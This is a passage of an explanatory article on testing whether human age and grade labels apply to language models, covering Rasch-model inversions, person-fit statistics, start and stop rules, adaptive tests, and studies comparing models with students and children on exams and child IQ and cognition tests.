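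The ability $\theta$ cancels out, so if the test taker passes exactly one of the two items, the chance that it is the harder one is $1/(1+e^d)$ whether the test taker is weak or strong.

| Gap in difficulty (logits) | Chance that the one item passed is the harder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

An inversion between items of similar difficulty is thus unremarkable, and one between items four logits apart should be rare.

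The cancellation also gives a test of whether two groups belong on the same scale. In *Measurement Essentials*, Wright and Stone (1999) consider only people who pass exactly one of two items. In their example, 90% of these people pass the easier item and 10% the harder one, a ratio of 9 to 1. If other groups give ratios of 8.5 or 9.5 to 1, they accept that the difference in difficulty is fixed. If the ratio changes substantially from group to group, something else about the groups is affecting the answers, and the items have no common difficulty. The ratio changes in this way for the false belief and hidden emotion tasks. Among children who passed only one of the two, the split between false belief and hidden emotion was 15 to 1 for typical children and 5 to 9 for autistic children. The same comparison works for a set of children and a set of AI models.

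(It is tempting to estimate $d$ from the pass rates, since tests often publish nothing else. For the typical children, the odds of passing were 50 to 18 on false belief and 36 to 32 on hidden emotion, which suggests a gap of 0.9 logits. The 15-to-1 ratio suggests 2.7. The ratio is itself imprecise because it rests on a single inversion, but pass rates do tend to understate the gap when the group varies widely in ability. A tester who uses them will expect too many inversions and may excuse a disorderly record.)

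For the ten-item test, suppose that neighbouring items are one logit apart. Under the Rasch model, among test takers who pass six items, each inversion makes a record less likely by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Adding up the probabilities of all 210 possible records shows that just over half of these test takers should have no inversions, and that the average is 1.1. The child's record is therefore quite ordinary. About one in ten million of these test takers should have 18 or more inversions.

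If the items are only half a logit apart, the expected number of inversions rises to 3.7, and 18 or more should occur about one time in 3,000. Both spacings are realistic. Wright and Stone gave 17 arithmetic items to 270 pupils in grades one to six, and the difficulties covered about 12 logits, an average gap of 0.75 between neighboring items. At either spacing, chance is a poor explanation for the model's record, so we can reasonably conclude that the model does not follow the children's order.

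### What guessing does

The formula assumes that a test taker who is far below an item almost never passes it. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who doesn't know the answer can guess and be right a quarter of the time. If we assume that test takers guess whenever they would otherwise fail an item, their ability no longer cancels out of the formula. For two items four logits apart, the next table shows the chance that a test taker who passes exactly one has passed the harder one.

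| Test taker's ability | Without guessing | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 logits above the harder item | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Midway between the two items | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 logits below the easier item | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Guessing hardly affects a test taker who knows the answers to both items, but if it knows neither, which one it gets right is close to random. A weak model on a multiple-choice exam will therefore have many inversions even if the little it knows follows the children's order perfectly.

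Guessing can explain some surprising passes more easily than surprising failures. The invented model would pass both items 9 and 10 by blind guessing once in 16 attempts. But guessing can't explain a failure on item 1, because a test taker who knows the answer doesn't need to guess.

### Person-fit statistics for a single model

Person-fit statistics measure how well one test taker's passes and failures match what the scale predicts for that test taker's score. The share of inversions is a simple one. The others below also account for how far apart the items are in difficulty. They start from an estimate of the test taker's ability, which the Rasch model uses to give a probability $P_i$ of passing each item $i$. Let $X_i$ be 1 for a pass on item $i$ and 0 for a failure.

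The standardized log-likelihood, written $l_z$, measures how probable the whole record is. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes it as one of the most popular person-fit statistics. We first add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers that the test taker actually gave:

$$l = \sum_i \left[ X_i \log P_i + (1-X_i)\log(1-P_i) \right]$$

We then subtract the mean of $l$ under the Rasch model and divide by the standard deviation to get $l_z$. A negative $l_z$ means that the record is less probable than usual for someone of that ability. If $l_z$ followed the standard normal distribution, 5% of ordinary test takers would fall below −1.64.

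The outfit and infit mean squares use the gap between each answer and its probability:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(X_i-P_i)^2}{P_i(1-P_i)} \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum_i (X_i-P_i)^2}{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)}$$

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of about 1. He and colleagues give 0.7 to 1.3 or 0.8 to 1.2 as the usual acceptable ranges. Values above 1 mean the answers are more erratic than the Rasch model predicts, and values below 1 mean they are more orderly. Outfit is much more sensitive than infit to surprising answers on items far from the test taker's level, because it divides each item's squared residual by $P_i(1-P_i)$, which is tiny for those items.

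With the ten items one logit apart, the results are:

| | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 | 6 |
| Inversions | 1 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| $l_z$ | 0.4 | −10.0 |
| Outfit | 0.4 | 34 |
| Infit | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The child's outfit is below the usual range only because the answers are unusually orderly, which does not count against an age label. All three statistics flag the model. Nearly three quarters of the model's outfit comes from its failure on item 1, which a test taker with a total of 6 should pass 99.6% of the time.

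The normal distribution puts the chance of an $l_z$ as low as −10 at less than one in a billion billion, but the exact calculation for this test gave about one in ten million. With so few items, listing or simulating the possible records is safer than relying on the normal curve. Even on long tests, $l_z$ doesn't quite follow that curve when the tester has estimated ability from the same answers. Sinharay reports that it then varies less than the curve implies, so the usual cut-off flags too few people. A corrected version, $l_z^*$, based on work by Snijders in 2001, removes this problem for long tests.

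Infit and outfit can lead to different conclusions about the same test taker. *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a help page for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, gives the example of a test taker who fails the easiest of 16 items and otherwise follows the order perfectly. The outfit is 3.8, but the infit is 1.0. A tester who looked only at infit would miss this failure, which is the kind that makes an age label misleading.

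The same help page gives identical values, 3.8 and 1.0, for someone who follows the order perfectly except for a lucky pass on the hardest item. But an unexpected pass on a hard item is consistent with labelling a test taker as able to do what eight-year-olds can do, while a failure on an easy item is not. So a person-fit statistic can show that a record is unusual, but the tester still has to look at which easy items the model failed.

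### Start and stop rules

In many tests for children, the examiner starts at an item that suits the child's age, gives credit for the skipped easier items if the child does well, and stops after a run of failures. Binet's 1911 rule already gave such credit for the ages below its starting point. Basaraba, Yovanoff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Stopping Rules for Fixed-Form Formative Assessments* that stopping rules are meant to end a test when a pattern of wrong answers makes another right one sufficiently unlikely. Stopping therefore assumes that a child who fails several items would probably fail the later, harder ones too, and giving credit assumes that a child who does well on the first items given would probably have passed the easier ones.

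Suppose the examiner starts the ten-item test at item 5 and credits all earlier items once the test taker has passed three in a row. If one of the first three answers is wrong, the examiner steps back to easier items until the test taker passes three in a row. The model passes items 5, 6 and 7 and receives credit for items 1 to 4, three of which it would have failed. It then fails item 8 and passes items 9 and 10, for a score of 9.

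Suppose the examiner starts at item 1 and stops after two failures in a row. The model fails item 1, passes item 2, and fails items 3 and 4. The test ends there with a score of 1.

| Procedure | Child's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items | 6 | 6 |
| Start at item 5, with credit for earlier items | 6 | 9 |
| Start at item 1, stop after two failures in a row | 6 | 1 |

The child scores 6 each way. When the test starts at item 5, the child passes that item and fails item 6, so the examiner goes back to items 4 and 3. The child passes both, which completes the run of three and earns credit for items 1 and 2. Under the stop rule, the test continues after the single failure on item 6 and ends with the failures on items 8 and 9, which come after the child's last pass.

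According to Wright and Stone, Thurstone asked in 1926 that an examiner's starting and stopping points not directly affect a person's score. The model's score does not meet this requirement, though the child's does. If the examiner stopped after three failures in a row instead of two, the model would reach the end of the test and score 6.

These procedures also hide evidence that the model doesn't follow the order. After the start at item 5, its scored record is 1111111011, which has only two inversions. After the early stop, the record is 0100000000, which has one. Winsteps describes the same effect in Binet-type tests, where the scorer counts unasked easier items as passes and unasked harder items as failures. These filled-in answers always agree with the order, so the record may look more orderly than it would if the test taker had answered every item.

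Skipping items can distort ordinary people's scores too. *Treatment of Not-Administered Items on Individually Administered Intelligence Tests (2012)* points out that the missing answers are not missing at random, since whether an examiner gives the later items depends on the earlier answers. In *How Much Bias in answer till 3 wrong?*, Wolfe and Linacre (2000) simulated people whose answers follow the Rasch model. Each began with an item three logits below their ability and stopped after three failures in a row. The average bias was negligible, but the effect on some individuals was huge. They warned against using the rule with items of closely spaced difficulty, which give a person many chances to fail three in a row through bad luck.

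Tests stop early to spare people a long and discouraging session. *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests (2025)* describes discontinue rules as a way to avoid overburdening test takers. This reason hardly applies to a language model, which can answer every item at little cost. If the published norms for children rest on a start or stop rule, the tester can still give the model all the items and apply the rule to the record afterwards. That yields a score comparable with the norms, and the tester can use the full record to check whether the score means the same thing for the model as for children.

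### Adaptive tests

A computer adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far, usually giving a harder item after a pass and an easier one after a failure. If the test taker follows the assumed order of difficulty, this saves time because items far above or below their level reveal little about that level.

A simple adaptive version of the ten-item test begins at item 5 and halves the remaining range after each answer. The model passes item 5, fails item 8, and then passes items 6 and 7. The test places it at level 7 after these four answers, which fit the assumed order of difficulty perfectly. The test never gives the model items 1, 3 and 4. The child passes item 5, fails items 8 and 6, and ends at level 5. The adaptive test therefore ranks the model two levels above the child, although both have the same total on the full test.

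Adaptive tests in real use have more items and estimate ability from probabilities, so one slip on item 6 would affect the child's result less. More items of the same kind would not help with the model, because a test that concentrates on items near the estimated level rarely includes the easy questions that would expose the problem. An adaptive test used for an age label should also include a fixed set of easy items given to every model.

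### Setting up the check for a model

A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so one failure on an easy item could be a slip. Suppose a model passes each of 20 easy items 95% of the time. If the tester gives each item once, the chance that the model fails at least one is 64%. If the tester gives each item five times and counts it as failed only when most of the answers are wrong, that chance falls to about 2%. The tester should still report how often the model passed each item, because a person who uses the model usually sees only one answer, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. Varying the wording and the numbers also helps, since five runs of an identical question may repeat the same misreading.

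The answer format should match the one the children had. If the children had to explain their answers and the model only picks from four options, the model can pass some items by guessing, which the children could not do. Open answers reduce this problem but create another, because a marking program may reject a correct answer in the wrong form, such as "six" instead of "6". The tester needs to read the failures on easy items, and a capable model will have few enough to check by hand.

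The test must also include enough easy items. A test that begins near the model's supposed level cannot reveal failures below it. If a model passes all 30 easy items in a test, its true failure rate on such items could still be as high as about 10%. With 60 items and no failures, the limit is about 5%, and with 300 it is about 1%. These figures treat the items as independent examples of the skill, so 300 near-copies of one sum would not support the 1% limit.

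The best comparison is with the inversion rate of real children. For each child in the norm group with about the same total as the AI model, the tester calculates the share of possible inversions that occur, then sees where the AI model's share falls among the children's. This method allows for the carelessness, guessing and uneven interests that also affect children, and it does not depend on the Rasch model being right. It requires each child's answers item by item. If only the item difficulties are available, the tester can compare the AI model with records simulated from the Rasch model, but real children may be less orderly than simulated ones.

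*Person Fit Statistics* repeats four options from human testing, which Smith listed in 1985, for a record that fails the comparison: report separate estimates for the parts of the test that do fit, correct the record and estimate again, withhold the result and retest, or decide that the error is too small to matter. Correcting the record makes sense when the marking program has rejected a right answer. Deleting a model's real failures on easy items because they don't fit would be wrong, since the check is meant to find those failures.

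## Running the check on school and professional exams

Many exam boards try out items on students, so exams are among the few tests with measured human difficulties for hundreds of items. Researchers can use these difficulties to check whether a language model follows the human order. Some studies instead use difficulties calculated from other models' answers, which can show only whether the model resembles other models.

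### Twenty-one models on four exams

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how difficult test items are for people and for 21 language models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025). It used 667 items from the United States medical licensing exam, each tried out on more than 300 medical students, and 793 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. It also used 1,338 reading and writing items and 1,385 mathematics items from the SAT, the American college admission test. The SAT items are graded only as easy, medium or hard.

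Li and colleagues treated the 21 models like a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their passes and failures to estimate each item's difficulty for machines. They then calculated the rank correlation between machine and human difficulty, which is 1 if the two orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Exam | Rank correlation | Saturated, hardest third | Saturated, other items | Easiest third, most models fail |
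|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 78% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading; SAT reading and writing | 0.30–0.31 | 22–26% | 42–56% | 0.0–0.4% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 66% | 1.3% |

An item is saturated when nearly all models pass it, here at least 19 of the 21, so that it no longer helps rank them. Li and colleagues define the savant rate as the share of the items hardest for people that are saturated. The last column shows their brittleness rate, which is the share of the items easiest for people that fewer than half of the models pass. The column for the other items gives approximate values, calculated from the overall saturation rates, such as 75.6% for the medical exam.

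On these exams, an item's difficulty for humans has mostly stopped predicting whether models will pass it. Of the medical items that students find hardest, 70.4% are saturated, meaning that nearly all models pass them, compared with 78% of the other medical items. The order did not reverse on any of the four exams, since the correlation was never negative and the models never failed many of the easy items.

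A grade label based on such an exam fails mainly because the exam is saturated. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical items and 97.6% of the SAT reading and writing items correctly, which puts it near the top of the range. The hard items separate excellent students from good ones, but they do little to separate one strong model from another.

Saturation does not explain all of the low medical correlation. In a Rasch fit, an item's machine difficulty depends only on how many models pass it, so the saturated items are tied or nearly tied. If they were all exactly tied, and the other 24.4% were the items hardest for students, ranked in the same order as for students, the correlation would be about 0.75. The actual correlation is 0.13. About 40% of the unsaturated medical items are among the third that students find hardest, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

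The rates also depend on which models are in the pool. The two Llama 2 models passed 23% and 27% of the SAT mathematics items, about what guessing among four options would give. Probably more than half of the items were failed by both models, and such an item could count as saturated only if all 19 other models passed it. The saturation rate would be higher without those two models, and probably higher still with a pool of 2026 models.

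Llama 2 also shows a reversal between exams, which the rates within each exam leave out. Its 7-billion-parameter version passed 71% of the medical licensing items, 40% of the Cambridge reading items and 23% of the SAT mathematics items. American doctors generally learn the mathematics on the SAT years before they learn medicine. For GPT-5 the gap has almost closed, with between 92% and 98% on all four exams. (The medical figures need some caution. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 78.0% of those items, about the same as the much older Llama 2 13B, which looks more like a problem with formatting or marking than a lack of medical knowledge.)

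A tester who has no student data could ask a model how hard each item is. Li and colleagues tried this, giving each model the item and its correct answer. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The average model's estimates matched human difficulty no better than machine difficulty did on three of the four exams, and slightly better on SAT mathematics (0.41 against 0.39). Li and colleagues conclude that machine difficulty agrees with human difficulty even less than the models' estimates do, which is true of the better estimators.

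Telling models to answer as a weak, average or strong student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a model told to play a weak student still correctly answered the questions that a weak student would get wrong.

### Failures that the rates can hide

The brittleness rate counts only the easy items that most models fail, so it can be zero even if every model fails some easy items. Suppose that 20 models take the same 100 easy items, and that each model fails five items that all the others pass. Every item has a pass rate of 95%, so the brittleness rate is zero and every item is saturated, but each model has failed five items that a person at its supposed level would pass.

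Something like this could be true of the real models. GPT-5 failed about 36 of the 667 medical items. If its failures were unrelated to human difficulty, about 12 of them would be among the third of items that students find easiest, and we could not tell this from either of the two rates. To label GPT-5, we would need the students' pass rate on each item it failed.

Earlier models did fail easy items. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Items that people find easier were generally easier for the models too. But the models made errors at every level of difficulty, so a user could not pick out a set of easy tasks and rely on the model for those. The newest models in that comparison date from 2023. The low brittleness rates in Li and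 colleagues' newer results do not contradict this finding, because scattered errors on easy items would leave those rates low.

### Individual models and students' item statistics

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) examined each model separately, using question difficulties based on student data. They tested 18 downloadable models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 504 Cambridge reading questions and 549 reading, history and economics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12.

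Säuberli and colleagues used the probability each model gave to the letter of the correct option, rather than marking its answers as passes and failures. They could do this because a language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the same items are hard for a model and for pupils, this probability should be lower on items that fewer pupils pass. The researchers averaged it over four orderings of the options, because models are sensitive to the order. They also adjusted each model's overall confidence to match the pupils' answers as closely as possible, which gave the models the best chance of resembling the pupils.

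The models' probabilities agreed only weakly with the students' pass rates. Agreement was strongest on the easiest level of the Cambridge questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On the American items, most of the correlations that differed reliably from zero were in reading and eighth-grade history. Neither model size nor model family had a clear effect, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

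For some models, the correlation on fourth-grade history items was negative, meaning that they were more confident on items that fourth graders find harder. This is closer to a reversed order than any result on the four exams above, but it is not strong evidence of one. There were few history items for each grade and skill, and some came with pictures that the models received only as written descriptions. The models are also so alike that a few odd items could produce the same negative correlation in several of them. Moreover, a model can be less confident on an easy item and still get it right. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on an easy item and 0.9 on a hard one, it passes both, so there is no inversion.

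The models also made different mistakes from pupils. On some items, many pupils choose the same wrong answer. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that treats all wrong options as equally attractive. Only a few very large models reliably beat it, and only on the easiest Cambridge level. So even if a model gets the same total score as a typical fourth grader, a teacher cannot assume that its mistakes come from a fourth grader's misunderstandings.

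### Brazil's ENEM exam

Millions of Brazilians take the ENEM each year to get into university. It has 45 multiple-choice items in each of four areas: mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages. The official scoring uses item difficulties measured on the candidates, and it adds two numbers per item to the Rasch model, one for how sharply the item separates strong candidates from weak ones and one for the chance of guessing it. Two candidates with the same number of correct answers can therefore receive different scores, depending on which ones they got right.

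*Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Taschetto and Fileto, 2025) applied the official human calibration to ten models. The reported accuracies imply that DeepSeek R1 answered 135 of 179 items correctly and GPT-4o answered 134. But on the human scale, R1 scored 1.27 and GPT-4o scored 1.73, almost half a standard deviation higher.

The results by subject suggest why:

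| Model | Mathematics | Natural sciences | Human sciences | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 68% | 67% | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 80% | 96% | 93% |
| o3 | 84% | 96% | 100% | 98% |

Mathematics is the hardest area for candidates, who pass 34% of its items on average. Most of GPT-4o's failures were there, as they would be for many strong candidates. R1 lost more items in subjects that candidates find easier, and on a single scale for the whole exam, such failures lower the score more. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Taschetto and Fileto report scores and accuracies but not person fit. At least one of their scores is also hard to believe. Llama 4 Scout passed 27% of the mathematics items, slightly fewer than GPT-4o, but its mathematics score is 0.80 and GPT-4o's is −0.42.

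The differences between subjects do not depend on those scores. GPT-4o did worse than the average candidate in mathematics and passed nearly everything in human sciences, so a single level for the whole exam would be wrong for both. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, performed much more evenly and came close to saturating the exam. It failed only ten items, but seven were in mathematics, the hardest area for people. We can't tell from subject totals whether those seven were hard or easy items.

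An older comparison used the students' actual answers instead of a scoring model. Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, gave the 2022 exam to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text. They tested whether the models answered like students from a particular social background and found that the models' answers matched no group. The models came closest to students in mathematics and natural sciences, where the models did worst. When a model is unsure, it spreads its probability over several options, much as a large group of students spreads its answers. The resemblance in these subjects came from uncertainty, so it would be a poor reason to give the model a student's grade.

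### Person fit with difficulties taken from models

The person-fit statistics described earlier are still rare in published work on language models. Luo, Wu and colleagues calculated one for 71 models on medical questions in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025). They drew 1,100 questions from three public collections, 100 for each of 11 topics, and kept 645 that appeared to measure a single ability within their topic. Their statistic, $Z_h$, is a standardized log-likelihood like $l_z$. They flagged a model on a topic if its $Z_h$ was below −1.96.

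Models at every level of ability had flagged records, but weak models had more. Most of the weak models' flagged records had three or more correct answers on items that fewer than a fifth of all models passed. Luo and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to question format. Guessing is a simpler explanation for much of it, since a model that guesses at random on 12 very hard items with four options will get three right on average.

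They also divided the questions into five tiers of difficulty and checked whether each model's pass rate fell from one tier to the next. GPT-5's did, down to 65.8% on the hardest tier. OpenAI's Codex Mini, third in the overall ranking, passed 88.5% of the easiest tier and 98.1% of the next. Luo and colleagues label a model "difficulty-insensitive" if its pass rate fails to fall at even one step, which is a very strict test. Many of the models with this label have rises of only a few percentage points, and some have pass rates that stayed the same. If the 1,100 questions were divided evenly, each tier would have 220, so Claude Sonnet 4's rise of 1.9 points would come from about four questions.

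Codex Mini's rise of 9.6 points is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect a gap in medical knowledge. The instructions required a single letter, and the marking program marked any other form of reply wrong. One small programming model in the same comparison scored only 14.8% overall, lower than blind guessing would usually give, so many of its replies were probably in the wrong form. A tester would have to read the failed answers to separate these causes.

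The main limitation for a grade label is that the difficulties come from the 71 models, so a good $Z_h$ means that a model tends to fail the questions that other models fail. On the licensing items in Li and colleagues' comparison, machine difficulty correlated at only 0.13 with students' difficulty. The two sets of medical questions differ, but a correlation that low makes it unsafe to assume that a model that fits the machine order also fits the students' order.

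*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses a human calibration, but for questionnaires rather than an exam, with a model filling them in while playing many different people. For 12 of the 14 questions, the infit of the model's answers was between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for people, so the model's answers were more predictable. The exception was a question on scanning a computer for malware, which the model treated as far harder to agree with than people did. Answers can therefore be unusually predictable overall while one item is badly out of place, which an average fit statistic could easily hide.

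### The same easy problem with different numbers

So far, the check has treated each item as one fixed question. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found that a model could pass or fail an easy problem depending on the numbers in it. Their problem gives the number of brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. They tested the models on four versions with different small numbers, at least 30 times each.

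The June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered one version of the question correctly almost every time and another almost never. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from the first half of 2024, also varied widely between versions, averaging 59% and 51%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer. When Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same opening but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, or how many siblings Alice has, the models did well and most of the variation disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers and understand families.

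GPT-4 would appear to have the skill if an exam happened to use the version it does well on, and to fail far below its supposed level if the exam used the version it does badly on. Giving the same version several times and taking the majority answer would not help, because the most frequent answer on the low-accuracy versions was wrong.

The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly all the original versions but did badly on an unpublished variant with both Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original problem was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could cause the pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the variant. Leaked items could therefore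 explain Claude's result, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

They then tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, on versions of the problem that were less likely to have leaked into training data. One version replaces the brothers and sisters with friends. The table compares the models' accuracy on that version with their accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students.

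| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |

All four did better on the competition than on the much simpler problem. This would be a very strange record for a person, but how large the gap is on a human scale is unknown, because Nezhurina and colleagues did not measure how many people solve the friends problem. They judged that adults find the original easy and that children arguably would too. Setting an age label would require measured pass rates for children of each age, since a child may well forget to count Alice.

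The results also describe older models than their January 2026 publication date suggests. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and o1-mini in September 2024. Two other models of that period, o1-preview and o3-mini, had only weak swings and averaged above 70% on the newer problems, although leaked items might have helped them. The swings are therefore good evidence about many models up to early 2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026. The published problems may be in a current model's training data, so a researcher testing one should write new problems of the same kind and give them to children as well.

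## Running the check on tests built for children

Most of the exams in the previous section start at about the level of a teenager, so they have few items easy enough to show whether a model can do what a young child can. Tests built for children have such items, and the best of them also have published norms, so a tester can look up the age at which a given score is average.

### A program with a verbal IQ of 100

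In a 2013 news release, *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*, the University of Illinois at Chicago announced that the AI system ConceptNet 4 was about as smart as the average four-year-old. ConceptNet 4 is a collection of everyday facts that a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered from web users. Each fact links two concepts by a relation, as in "a fawn is a deer".

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave ConceptNet the five verbal subtests of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, a standard test for children aged four to seven. The norms convert each subtest score to a scale on which children of a given age average 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers made up the examples in the table.

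| Subtest | Example | ConceptNet's score against four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both … | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

The verbal IQ combines three of these subtests, normally Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning. ConceptNet's scores on these add up to 30, which is average for a four-year-old and gives an IQ of 100. Its IQ was 88 against the norms for five-year-olds and 72 against those for seven-year-olds. The label "four years old" was therefore correct on the weak reading, which concerns only the total score.

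The total depends on the choice of subtests, though. An examiner may replace one of the usual three with Similarities or Comprehension. ConceptNet scores at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds with its best permitted combination and at the 21st with its worst.

Sloan said in the news release that if a child's scores varied this much, "it might be a symptom that something was wrong". How unusual the variation is depends on how strongly children's scores on the subtests correlate. If we assume that every pair of subtests correlates at 0.7, roughly one child in ten would have a gap of six points or more between the best and worst of the five scores, so a gap from 7 to 13 would be uncommon but not alarming.

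The 2010 release of ConceptNet had a much larger gap. It scored 19 on Similarities compared with four-year-olds and 11 compared with seven-year-olds, while its other results were close to those in the table. It would therefore have rated slightly above the average seven-year-old on Similarities alone, but below the average four-year-old on Comprehension alone. Under the same assumption about correlations, fewer than one child in 10,000 would have a gap of 12 points.

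Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that their results did not show that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They cited its uneven scores and its wrong answers, many of which no child would give. In one of their own practice items, the clues described a male animal with a mane, then an animal that lives in Africa, then a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's five highest-ranked answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat.

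The score also depended partly on the researchers' own work. ConceptNet could not process questions in plain English, so they wrote almost 500 lines of code to turn the questions into searches. When they found that ConceptNet answered nearly every question about color with "blue", they added a special routine for colors.

We can't count inversions from this study, because the published results are subtest totals and each subtest ends early after a run of failures. Counting them would require a test with public items and the children's answers to each item.

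### Six tasks and 1,547 children

The Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE) publishes such a test. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, used it to compare 22 vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. Nineteen of the models were open ones with between 256 million and 38 billion parameters. The other three were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All six tasks are multiple choice:

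- **Math**: recognizing and comparing numbers, arithmetic and fractions.
- **Matrix reasoning**: choosing the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern.
- **Theory of mind**: answering questions about what people in a story believe and feel.
- **Mental rotation**: deciding which of two shapes is the original turned around and which is its mirror image.
- **Sentence understanding**: matching a sentence to one of four pictures.
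- **Vocabulary**: matching a word to one of four pictures.

Most children took an adaptive version, so they did not all see the same items. Tan and colleagues used Rasch and similar models, with an allowance for guessing, to estimate how each child would have done on the items they hadn't seen. The AI models instead answered every item at least ten times, with the options in varying order. The adaptive version could have hidden their failures on easy items.

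Tan and colleagues don't convert any model's results into an age, but if they did, the age would vary widely by task. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the math items in the item-by-item comparison. Math alone would put them at the top of the test's range, and a perfect score can't show how far above it they are. On mental rotation, all 22 models scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. That score doesn't correspond to any age, because a five-year-old and a twelve-year-old would both get it by guessing. Vocabulary and sentence understanding would suggest a fairly high age for the larger models, and matrix reasoning a lower one.

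The researchers then compared models with children in three ways, starting with the difficulty of whole tasks. A model's accuracy on the six tasks generally correlated positively with the children's, and the correlation was higher for larger and more accurate models. To see how high it could reasonably be, the researchers repeatedly split the children into random halves and compared the halves with each other. Even the commercial models agreed with children significantly less than the halves agreed with each other, apparently because the models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation.

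With only six tasks, one odd result can change such a correlation a lot. Even a high correlation wouldn't justify a single age label. If children's accuracies on the six tasks ran from 60% to 70% and a model's ran from 50% to 100% with the same relative spacing, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would be behind the children on its worst task and far ahead on its best.

The comparison of items within each task is closer to a count of inversions. Most of these correlations were positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. (GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have none for math, since a model that passes everything finds no item harder than another.) Some of the disagreement has a clear pattern:

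- In math, multiplication and fractions were especially hard for children. The hardest items for the models, on average, were those that asked them to count things in a picture.
- In theory of mind, children found questions about reality, emotions and false beliefs unequally hard, while the models did about equally well on all three.
- In mental rotation, children found flat shapes easier than solid ones, and the models did better on solid ones. This is weak evidence of a different order, because the models were hardly better than chance on the task as a whole.

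These are averages over 22 models, and most of those are small. They don't show that the strongest models have trouble counting.

### Whether models make children's mistakes

Tan and colleagues also asked whether models choose the same wrong answers as children. They grouped the children by ability and compared how often each group and each model chose each option. If $d_k$ is the share of children who choose option $k$ and $m_k$ is the share of the model's runs that choose it, the difference is

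$$D = \sum_k d_k \log\frac{d_k}{m_k}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. In math, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models were closest to high-ability children, and the smallest models were closest to low-ability children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model. In mental rotation, the divergence was low at every ability level.

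A low divergence is easy to misread as a sign that a model thinks like a child. Suppose that 70% of a group of children choose the right answer and 10% choose each of three wrong ones. A model that picks at random among the four options has a divergence of 0.45. A model that is always right has a divergence of about 7.3, because the formula heavily penalizes it for never choosing answers that some children choose. (The exact value depends on the tiny number that the researchers add to each share to avoid dividing by zero.)

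Guessing could therefore explain the low values in mental rotation. It could also explain part of the match between small models and young children, since both probably guess often. Showing that they share particular misunderstandings would require the models to match the children's wrong answers better than a baseline that spreads its errors evenly, like the one Säuberli and colleagues used for exam questions.

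### How much the instructions matter

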